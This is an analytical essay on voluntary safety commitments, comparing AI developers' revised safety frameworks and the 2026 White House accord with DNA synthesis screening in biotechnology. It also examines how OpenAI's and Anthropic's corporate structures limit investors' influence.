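Fear of being sued under new laws is a less convincing explanation for why Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher reports that shortly before a California law on safety frameworks took effect in January 2026, the company published a separate and much thinner document to comply with it. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so the law gave Anthropic little reason to weaken it. Legal advice might better explain a change at xAI. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI committed to notifying the police immediately in certain emergencies,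 but by August it said only that it "may" notify them.

Governments can also influence companies' promises by being their customers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Political pressure and the hope of government money do not always change a company's policy, however. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its models.

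The companies' technical reasons explain some changes but not the most important ones. Anthropic's tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. That is a good reason to change the tests, but not by itself a reason to drop the commitment to pause if a better test found danger. Likewise, if Google had decided that doubling the pace of research was the wrong threshold, it could have chosen another number. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and said it would handle the problem through its other rules. This change is easier to defend on technical grounds, but critics noted that it also removed a possible obstacle to releases.

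Rivalry is the explanation with the most evidence, mainly because the companies cited it themselves and because the richest of them acted like the others. The argument that investors applied direct pressure is plausible, but no documents support it. That could change if a lawsuit or an official inquiry made board papers public.

### Promises kept, and the case for revisable ones

Companies have also kept promises even when doing so was a burden. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with little training to make biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards its policy required. These included filters that block dangerous conversations and stronger protection against theft of the model. OpenAI did much the same that July, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definite proof that it was.

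Even Anthropic's case raises some doubt. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, the company narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered some attacks by its own staff. Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders have difficulty judging changes made so close to a release, because a sensible correction can look the same as a change made for convenience.

Some safety frameworks have also become stronger in places. Google added manipulation, misaligned models and the risks of using a model internally before release to its framework. Meta described the threats in its framework in more detail and rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's ranking. Anthropic's risk reports may give outsiders more to examine than its old policy did. They are also easier to keep up under competition, since publishing a report is far less of a burden than stopping work.

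A company can pause without having promised to. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026 but still delayed two models that year, which was more cautious than its written policy implied.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky defends Anthropic's revision partly by arguing that the policy had always been open to change. The earlier version supports him. Stelling and colleagues report that it said "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, in which case Anthropic would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

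Many people did get that impression, some of them from Anthropic's staff. In a discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter recalled employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, therefore treats the change as a matter of trust. People may have joined the company or argued for lighter regulation because they believed it would stop when its rules required it to. If they were wrong, a clause deep in the policy does not make up for the choices they made based on that belief.

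Voluntary policies that companies can revise are easiest to defend when the alternative is no policy at all. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai had published no safety framework by mid-2026, so nobody can tell what, if anything, they have weakened. A public policy lets outsiders see when a company weakens its commitments and ask why. It also gives safety staff something to cite when a manager wants to skip a test. A company that could never revise its policy would probably be very cautious about what it promised.

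But a promise that a company can withdraw restrains it only as long as withdrawing costs more than keeping it. Suppose that breaking a promise would cost Anthropic $2 billion in lost staff, customers and goodwill. By the earlier estimate, a six-month delay would cost the company $11 billion to $28 billion at its late-2026 size. If those losses built up evenly, a promise that required a delay would be worth keeping only if the delay lasted less than about two to five weeks. The fine under the California law, at most $1 million per violation, would extend that limit by less than an hour.

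The $2 billion figure is a guess and may be much too high. Anthropic announced a $65 billion funding round three months after it dropped the pledge, so investors evidently did not punish it for the change, though this doesn't show that they wanted it. Companies also lose less by going back on a promise as more of them do so, because customers and staff have fewer stricter companies to turn to.

Anthropic could make its commitments harder to weaken, for example by publishing any weaker rule six months before it takes effect, or by letting an outside body decide whether an exception applies. Instead it has kept revising its policy quickly. By 8 July 2026 it had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revisions may fix mistakes, but they make it harder for outsiders to know what the company has promised at any given time.

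### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on one page. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company agreed to have:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemistry.
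2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord improves on the 2023 promises by being specific enough for outsiders to check, as Wang and colleagues had recommended. Anyone can ask a company to name its auditor and the members of its committee. These commitments would also mean real changes for some signatories. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks that companies had published by 2025, and gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI only 10% each for external audits and 10% or less for oversight of risk by a board committee.

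However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and tell it what to examine. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four steps requires the company to publish the findings. The steps also don't set a level of danger at which the company must stop training a model or keep it from the public. A company could therefore carry out all four steps and still release a model that its auditor considered unsafe.

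Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). They added that they would carry out the steps whether or not anyone required it. Some state laws already address similar issues, and a federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the beginning of February 2027.

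Shareholders could make the accord slightly more binding. All six signatories except OpenAI are now listed companies or belong to one. If a listed company told investors that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls when none had, and its shares fell once the truth came out, shareholders could sue. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to check such statements first. But US courts often treat a general commitment to safety as too vague to sue over, and any damages would go to shareholders rather than to the people a model had harmed. A company can also avoid the risk of a lawsuit by saying less about its safety controls.

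The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This could address the problem Kaplan described, because a developer loses less by pausing if its rivals have agreed to pause under the same conditions. But competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Until courts or Congress settle how far rivals may cooperate on safety, each company has legal and commercial reasons to make its commitments separately.

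## Voluntary safeguards in biotechnology

Biotechnology companies made joint safety promises long before AI developers did. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist manufacturers. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a fragment of smallpox DNA. The fragment was harmless by itself, but the story drew attention to how few checks there were on buying dangerous sequences. Three years later, five major manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common way to screen orders, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts.

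Until 2024 the US government recommended screening but did not penalize anyone for skipping it. Providers that screened therefore chose to spend money on a safeguard that mostly protects other people.

### What a provider checks

Under the consortium's protocol, a provider first compares the ordered DNA sequence with a database of known sequences to find the closest match, according to the Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. If that match belongs to a harmful pathogen, the provider's own specialists review the order. Many flagged orders are legitimate, because vaccine researchers need DNA from dangerous viruses.

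The provider also checks the customer. It may compare the name with official watchlists and confirm that the customer works at a real institution. For a flagged order, staff look for earlier publications or patents on the same organism, and may ask for a grant award or a biosafety approval. Consortium members also require a written description of the intended use before they sell DNA from regulated pathogens, according to Battelle's *What are the Components of an Effective Biosecurity Customer Screening Protocol?*. The provider then fills the order, refuses it or asks for more information.

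*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites these cost estimates. The averages are for orders longer than 200 base pairs, the paired letters of DNA.

| | Checking the sequence | Checking the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Average order | £0.10 | £0.95 |
| Flagged order | £0.53 | £73 |

Software does most of the work on the sequence, and several screening programs are free. Checking a flagged customer takes a skilled person's time.

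AI may reduce the cost of screening customers. In a test by Acelas and colleagues, the best AI system cost $1.18 per customer, including a person's time to make the final decision, while a person working alone cost $14.04. The two were about equally accurate. But the test covered only 41 customers, and the human screeners were two of the paper's authors, one of whom builds screening software for a living. The figures also exclude the cost of writing to customers for more documents.

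### How skipping the checks pays

Suppose two providers each sell a gene for £100 and spend £90 making and delivering it. Only one screens its orders.

| | Provider that screens | Provider that skips the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checks on an average order | £1.05 | £0 |
| Profit on an average order | £8.95 | £10 |
| Profit on a flagged order that it fills | −£63.53 | £10 |
| Profit on a flagged order that it refuses | −£73.53 | not applicable |

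The second provider can cut its price to £98.95 and still earn as much as the first. Few customers would switch to save 1%, but some would switch to get their DNA sooner. Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA provider, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, so a company that skips it may win the sale.

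The temptation is greatest for flagged orders, which most need checking. A provider can also save most of the £1.05 by running the software but reviewing its customers less carefully, and still tell the public that it screens.

The cost of these checks matters more when DNA is cheap. The same checks would take up a tenth of the price of a short fragment that sold for £10. According to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, the price of DNA has been falling while labour costs have risen, which makes it harder for companies that screen to compete.

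Providers disagree about how expensive screening is. In interviews for *Screening State of Play*, three consortium members with their own databases said screening was not too expensive. The other established members noticed the cost, which for some was mainly the time people spent reviewing flagged sequences. Seven providers charged customers for at least part of the cost of screening or import and export procedures.

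The public receives most of the benefit of screening. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), who campaign for mandatory screening, cite a British analysis in *Competitive Compliance* that valued it at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. At that rate, £1.05 of checks is worth about £3.70 to society. The estimate depends on how likely a biological attack is and how often screening would stop one, which nobody knows well. But even if the benefit were only a third of the estimate, the checks would still be worth slightly more than they cost.

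### Gaps in coverage

Most of the largest providers belong to the consortium, but about a fifth of orders still go unscreened. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report that major providers commonly screened orders in 2024, while smaller ones still did so inconsistently.

China has about 34% of the world's DNA providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, but no national rule on screening. Two of its major providers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the consortium. But Hovde and colleagues report that as of January 2026, only one Chinese company had declared that it met the US government's screening standard.

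Benchtop synthesizers create another gap because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no provider receives an order to check. Manufacturers can build screening into the machines and vet buyers. US guidance has recommended both since 2023, but it cannot affect machines that laboratories already own.

Estimates of coverage count the companies that say they screen, and nobody routinely checks whether they do it well. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that the field has no agreed way to verify a provider's claims. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 providers had failed the best-known outside test, which involved fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. One of the researchers, Kevin Esvelt, argues for stricter rules and helped to create a free screening service. A single test also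 can't show how providers' performance has changed since.

By 2030, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). These targets suggest that the industry still falls well short. The first target counts companies, so it is harder to meet than one that counts orders, because many small companies together sell only a small share of the DNA.

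### Why most large providers screen anyway

Mehta and Hopkins write that providers began to screen in the late 2000s partly to protect their reputations and partly because they expected regulation. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* adds that the industry wanted any future government rules to be well reasoned. A company that had already designed a workable system could show officials what to require.

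Hovde and colleagues report that industry representatives said even a near miss could be ruinous if the public blamed DNA makers for it. Because the blame would be shared, each company has a stronger reason to want its competitors to screen orders than to pay for its own screening.

Large customers provide a more direct incentive. The 2024 US screening framework required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from providers that met its standard. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, one such provider, says on its *Sequence Screening* page that it complies in order to serve those customers. IDT, one of the largest providers, lists screening among its advantages.

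In the earlier example, suppose each provider could sell 100,000 genes a year. Screening them all would cost £105,000 and leave a profit of £895,000. A provider that skipped screening would earn £1 million if every customer stayed, but only about £667,000 if a third of them insisted on screening and left. Screening is more profitable once more than 10.5% of orders come from customers who insist on it. A provider that sells only to private companies that never ask about screening has no such financial reason to screen.

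There is little direct evidence that investors encouraged or discouraged these safeguards. Twist Bioscience and Thermo Fisher Scientific, two of the largest American providers, are listed companies that screen, so their shareholders have at least tolerated the expense. Investors have been more hesitant about companies that develop screening tools. Several researchers told Hovde and colleagues that they wanted to turn their methods into businesses, but that uncertainty about future rules made it harder to raise money. Investors had a good commercial reason to hesitate, because a start-up cannot count on selling a safeguard that customers are not required to use.

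Neither example shows a fund telling a DNA company to weaken its checks. A founder who owned the whole company would save the same £1.05 an order by skipping them. Competition over price and speed therefore explains the unscreened orders even without pressure from investors, although an investor who demanded faster growth could strengthen the temptation to skip checks.

### Screening rules in the US, UK and EU

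Of the three, only the United States has a national screening rule with penalties, and it does not yet cover the whole market.

| | Who must comply | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Recipients of federal life-science funding and the suppliers they buy from | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility for more | Issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
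| United Kingdom | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | None | Published in October 2024 |
| European Union | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |

In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 DNA screening framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Ossoff (2026), a US senator, wrote to the White House asking whether a new one existed. The White House issued the new framework on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

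Under the 2024 framework, a provider only had to declare that it screened orders. Now it must use a screening program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has verified. The provider must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the single letters of DNA or RNA. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test both the programs and the providers itself.

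New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified program has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older machines but does not require it. 王 quotes experts who broadly welcome the policy but point out weaknesses. Esvelt considers some key terms vague. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, says NIST must do a lot of work in a short time without assured funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy does not address ways of making a pathogen that don't start with synthetic DNA.

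The policy's main gap is research done without federal money. NTI points out that suppliers that sell only to private customers still have little reason to bear the cost of screening. A future president could also revise the policy without Congress. Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening to the wider market. The Senate bill would set civil penalties of up to $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. If neither bill passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

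The EU's proposal goes further than the new US policy because it would apply regardless of who paid for the research. Member states would audit providers according to risk. In the example, the provider saves £105,000 a year by skipping checks on £10 million of sales. A fine of 5% of its revenue would be £500,000, so the fine would deter the provider only if it expected at least a 21% chance of being fined each year. Audits would therefore have to be fairly frequent, or providers would also have to fear losing customers.

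A rule in one country may also send buyers to cheaper providers abroad. The size of the American market limits this problem. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US accounts for 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases. They argue that a rule for the whole US market would affect roughly half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell there. A rule that covers only federally funded buyers will affect fewer orders.

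Large providers stand to gain from compulsory screening, because their less careful competitors would have to pay for it too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules could favour established companies, which find compliance easier. Hovde and colleagues think this unlikely, because screening is a small part of the cost of making DNA and free screening programs are available to everyone. They are probably right about ordinary orders if one in a hundred is flagged and each flagged order costs £73 to review. But a small provider that specializes in vaccine research could have many more flagged orders.

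### AI tools that design proteins

AI protein-design tools can propose enzymes or antibodies that do not exist in nature. A dangerous protein designed this way may not resemble anything in a provider's database, so these tools could make sequence checks less reliable. In March 2024 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington and other developers published a joint statement, which appears in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

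The scientists who signed the statement promised, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen, to support tests of what their tools could do and to report worrying research. The promise about DNA is the easiest to check because laboratories have invoices for their purchases. It also strengthens providers' commercial reason to screen, since more customers require it. But the statement did not set a level of danger at which a developer should keep a model private, so developers have made that decision case by case.

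In May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, presented AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins fit together with drugs and other molecules. At first they did not publish its code and let outsiders use the model only through a website that restricted use. A DeepMind executive told *Nature* that the company wanted to give scientists access without compromising Isomorphic's drug business. After researchers protested, DeepMind released the code that November and let academics apply for the model's weights for non-commercial use.

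EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that had just raised $142 million, released a small version of its ESM3 model in June 2024. Before training that version, it removed data on viruses and on certain dangerous organisms and toxins. It offered the larger versions only through its own service. In February 2025 the non-profit Arc Institute released Evo 2, a model that can write DNA sequences, and made its weights freely available. Arc had trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants.

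Commercial pressure gave these developers reasons to keep models private. Isomorphic had a reason to keep AlphaFold 3 from rival drug companies, and EvolutionaryScale could charge for its larger models. Keeping a model private can protect both profits and the public, so it is poor evidence of a safety motive. What a developer chooses to restrict is better evidence. DeepMind's limits on commercial use protected its business, while EvolutionaryScale earned nothing directly by removing virus data from a free model.

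Arc has no shareholders and took a similar precaution, so developers can reach the same decision with or without investors. Three releases are too few to show whether investors make such precautions more or less common. The developers can't recall a freely available model if someone later finds a dangerous use for it.

### Checks before an investment

Sengupta and Samani argue in ImpactAlpha that life-science venture funds should require a safety review before they invest in a company. They say start-ups are especially prone to accidents because these companies have few compliance staff and often change their methods. They also warn that neglecting the risk could lead to lawsuits and make it harder to insure the company's directors.

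Sengupta and Samani's example of EcoHealth Alliance, a US research non-profit, supports their argument less well. The US government suspended EcoHealth's funding after questions about research in China, even though nobody had shown that its projects caused COVID-19. Sengupta and Samani conclude that the public judges funders by how they supervise research. But the suspension hurt EcoHealth, which received the money, and its main funder was a government rather than an investor. A venture fund with twenty companies might lose one of them in a similar scandal and suffer little other harm.

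The operators of a laboratory in Reedley, California, stored pathogens without permits and lacked basic safety procedures. Federal indictments followed. An investor would probably have discovered these problems just by asking for the permits.

Guidance from NTI (2026) tells funders to consider the type of research, the safety and security of the place where it happens, and the harm an accident or deliberate misuse could do to the wider population. Some proposals should not go ahead. For others, a fund could ask a company to show that:

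- its laboratory meets the World Health Organization's biosafety standards and has a qualified biosafety officer,
- it vets staff and controls who can reach dangerous materials,
- it reviews sensitive findings before publishing them,
- it has a plan for an accident or an unexpectedly dangerous result.

A fund considering a DNA provider could also ask what share of orders the company screens and who reviews the flagged ones.

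Few investors seem to require a full biosecurity review before they invest. Sengupta and Samani write that some have begun to ask about containment and emergency plans, but they name no venture firm that makes a full review a condition of investment. They point to the International Bio Funders Compact, a pledge by life-science funders to consider biosecurity risks early. However, NTI, which promotes the compact, says that most funders do no rigorous biosecurity review and have no agreed best practice to follow. Funds Europe, by contrast, says that private investors already check that nobody will misuse a company's technology, but it gives no figures.

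Cost may explain part of this reluctance. Suppose an accident would close a company and do $1 billion of harm to the public, and a $20,000 review would lower the chance of that accident by a tenth of a percentage point. The review would save a fund with a $4 million stake an expected $4,000 and the public an expected $1 million. The fund would pay for the review only if it also helped the company win customers or get insurance, or if the fund's backers insisted.

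A fund that asks more questions than its competitors may also lose a promising company to one that asks fewer. If every fund required a review, founders could not avoid it by going to another fund. NTI's *Instituting Biosecurity Investment* (2018) proposed setting aside 1% of early investment in biotechnology companies for biosecurity. On a $4 million investment, that would be $40,000, enough to pay for the review in the example twice. A voluntary contribution of 1% has the same weakness as voluntary screening, because a company that declined to set it aside would have more to spend on research.

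The new US screening policy will make one part of a venture fund's review much cheaper, because the fund won't need its own expert to judge screening software. Once NIST has verified the screening programs and the government has certified suppliers, the fund can ask a DNA company for its certificate and ask other start-ups to buy only from certified suppliers. To assess how a laboratory handles live pathogens, the fund will still need to send someone who understands the work.

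A review before the first investment can't cover research that the company has not yet planned. A drug start-up may begin with harmless proteins and move on to a live virus two years later, after the original fund's stake has shrunk. Since venture funds often pay in instalments, they could repeat the review before each payment, when the company still needs their money.

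## Company structures meant to limit investors' influence

A safety review before an investment happens only if the investor wants one. Some AI companies have instead tried to protect safety by changing whom their directors must serve and who can replace those directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest, and both have revised these structures as they raised more money.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

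Directors of an ordinary US company may spend money on safety if they can argue that shareholders will eventually benefit, but their legal position is weaker if they admit that shareholders will lose. In 2010 the founders of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, told a Delaware court that they had restricted what eBay could do with its minority stake in order to protect the site's community-minded culture. The judge struck down the restriction and held that directors who choose a for-profit company must serve its shareholders.

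The directors of a public benefit corporation, a type of US company, must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it tells investors in its prospectus that directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

In the earlier example, a safeguard cost a company $100 million, saved it $50 million in expected losses and saved the public $2.5 billion. Directors of an ordinary company would struggle to justify it to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could buy it and give the public benefit as their reason, but they could also decline, because the law does not specify how much weight they must give the public's interests.

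Only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, those suing must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. At a private company worth $1 trillion, they would need $20 billion of stock. Someone harmed by an AI model might sue over the injury, but could not sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose.

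Shareholders are unlikely enforcers, since winning in court would reduce their own profits. They would also probably lose, because a court will accept a decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and did not do something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Even directors who lose rarely have to pay damages.

Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but lets it choose its own measures. Since 2020, a simple majority of votes has been enough to turn one back into an ordinary company, unless its certificate of incorporation requires more. The form gives directors a legal defence for acting cautiously but does little to penalise carelessness.

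### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. It raised roughly $135 million in donations in its first years, far too little to pay for the computers it wanted. In March 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the charity.

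An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If its share of the profits came to $3 billion, the charity would get the other $2 billion. But a product launch that raised the investor's expected payout from $200 million to $250 million was still worth the full $50 million to it, as it would be with ordinary shares. The cap therefore did little to make investors patient before profits reached it.

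OpenAI relied more on the charity's board to restrain investors. The board controlled the for-profit subsidiary, and most board members could not hold a stake in it. The subsidiary also told investors in its agreement to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no seat on the board.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that they could do so because they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Some investors considered suing but had little legal basis.

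By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to use its technology, so it could have continued much of the work without the charity.

The employees had money at stake too. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt. An employee who had planned to sell $2 million of shares might have ended up with very little. Many employees also admired Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly, so it is unclear how many would have signed without this financial stake.

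Altman returned after five days. *TIME* attributes this to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held equity. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

The investors got their way without having any votes, but the decision they overturned was not about safety. The law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it had not come from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. A board that could show staff a dangerous test result might keep more of their support than one that accused a popular chief executive of a lack of candour. But if the staff still left, that board would face the same problem, because it would have little left to control without the company's researchers.

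### Funding that depended on a new structure

Investors then wrote their demands for restructuring into their contracts with OpenAI. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. The round led by SoftBank in March 2025 could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

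These terms are the clearest evidence from either industry that investors used money to change how a company was governed. The investors wanted to replace the structure OpenAI had created to keep profit from controlling its decisions, though they did not ask OpenAI to drop a safety test.

OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to become a public benefit corporation that the charity would no longer control. It had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there, and in May 2025 it agreed to leave the charity in charge. It completed the change that October and removed the caps on profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the new company, then worth some $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

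The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general also obtained two terms that go further than the law on public benefit corporations. When deciding questions of safety or security, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it.

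This arrangement is weak because the Foundation's and the company's boards had almost the same members when it began, including Altman, so the Foundation can check the company only if its directors are willing to check themselves. But two public officials can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the agreement, while an ordinary public benefit corporation has no such enforcer.

That agreement may not last. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify it.

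Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, tried to undo its restructuring in court, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charity. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. This left the restructuring in place, but the court did not decide whether a charity may turn its research into a business in this way.

### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

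Anthropic, founded by seven former OpenAI employees, keeps more of the usual company structure. Its directors serve the company and its shareholders, within the limits of a public benefit corporation. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, helps choose those directors.

Anthropic added a founders' share when it listed in November 2026. The prospectus sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the profits |
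|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

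General votes cover shareholder resolutions and the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If Anthropic sold twice as many Class A shares to the public, the founders' share would still carry 50.1% of the vote. Class A shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders if the founders vote together.

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four can decide. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that if no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share expires after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. If exactly three remained, two could control a company worth well over a trillion dollars.

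Each founder also owns Class A shares, which carry about 1.6% of all votes after the listing, according to Financial Express. Together with the special share, these give the founders about 61% of the votes when they all vote the same way. They could give most of their Class A shares away and keep control, because the special share does not depend on how many other shares they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

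Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more say over the board than over shareholder resolutions. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the trust to choose one of five directors at first, and three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trust also had a right to advance notice of certain important decisions. It was set up to serve a purpose rather than particular people, so it has no ordinary beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting them.

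Anthropic says it designed the trust so that the trustees have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was empty. None of the four built a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

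Anthropic's trustees cannot run the company either. A company spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even after it had chosen most of the board, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The directors it elects could still dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, as most boards can.

### The seventh director

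The trust's majority depends on a single seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board six weeks before the listing. The trust could fill four of the seven seats but had filled only three. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders, mostly outside investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi.

With six directors in place, the trust's three could not outvote the other three, and under the rules then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. If the trust's directors had wanted a delay and the other three had not, Amodei would have decided. The trust's directors needed only one colleague to agree with them. The trust lacked a majority only because the seventh seat was vacant, and it could have filled that seat at any time.

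The listing removed investors' one reserved board seat. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders' company now elect every director between them. The founders also have some influence over who is nominated. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, which would normally consist of independent members.

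### Overruling the trust

Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, as Fortune reported in June 2026. Outsiders could not check the exact terms. loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it was in the trust's agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

This was a serious weakness because investors who disliked a delay could have threatened to abolish the body that chose most of the board, and a trustee who knew this might have avoided confronting them. The strength of the threat would have depended largely on whose votes counted towards the supermajority. If abolishing the body took 75% of the votes, for example, founders and staff with just over a quarter could have blocked it.

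The structure for the listing appears to move the power to overrule the trust from investors to people inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving this power to the founders and employees jointly. That would explain why employees received Class E shares, whose only use is to vote on limited matters. A founder who wanted to weaken the trust would have to persuade the staff as well as the other founders.

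Employees may be a better safeguard than investors, because many joined Anthropic for its stated mission and would see a dangerous release up close. But they also have a financial interest, since much of their wealth is in Anthropic's ordinary shares and options, even though Class E shares pay nothing. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had similarly mixed motives and sided with the chief executive against the board.

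Anthropic has also planned for the loss of both special shares. After the founders' share expires, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the terms ending each year, according to KSL. This slows attempts to take over the board. If the trust's share went to someone who did not care about the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, though, as with any public benefit corporation, it would be difficult to find someone to enforce them.

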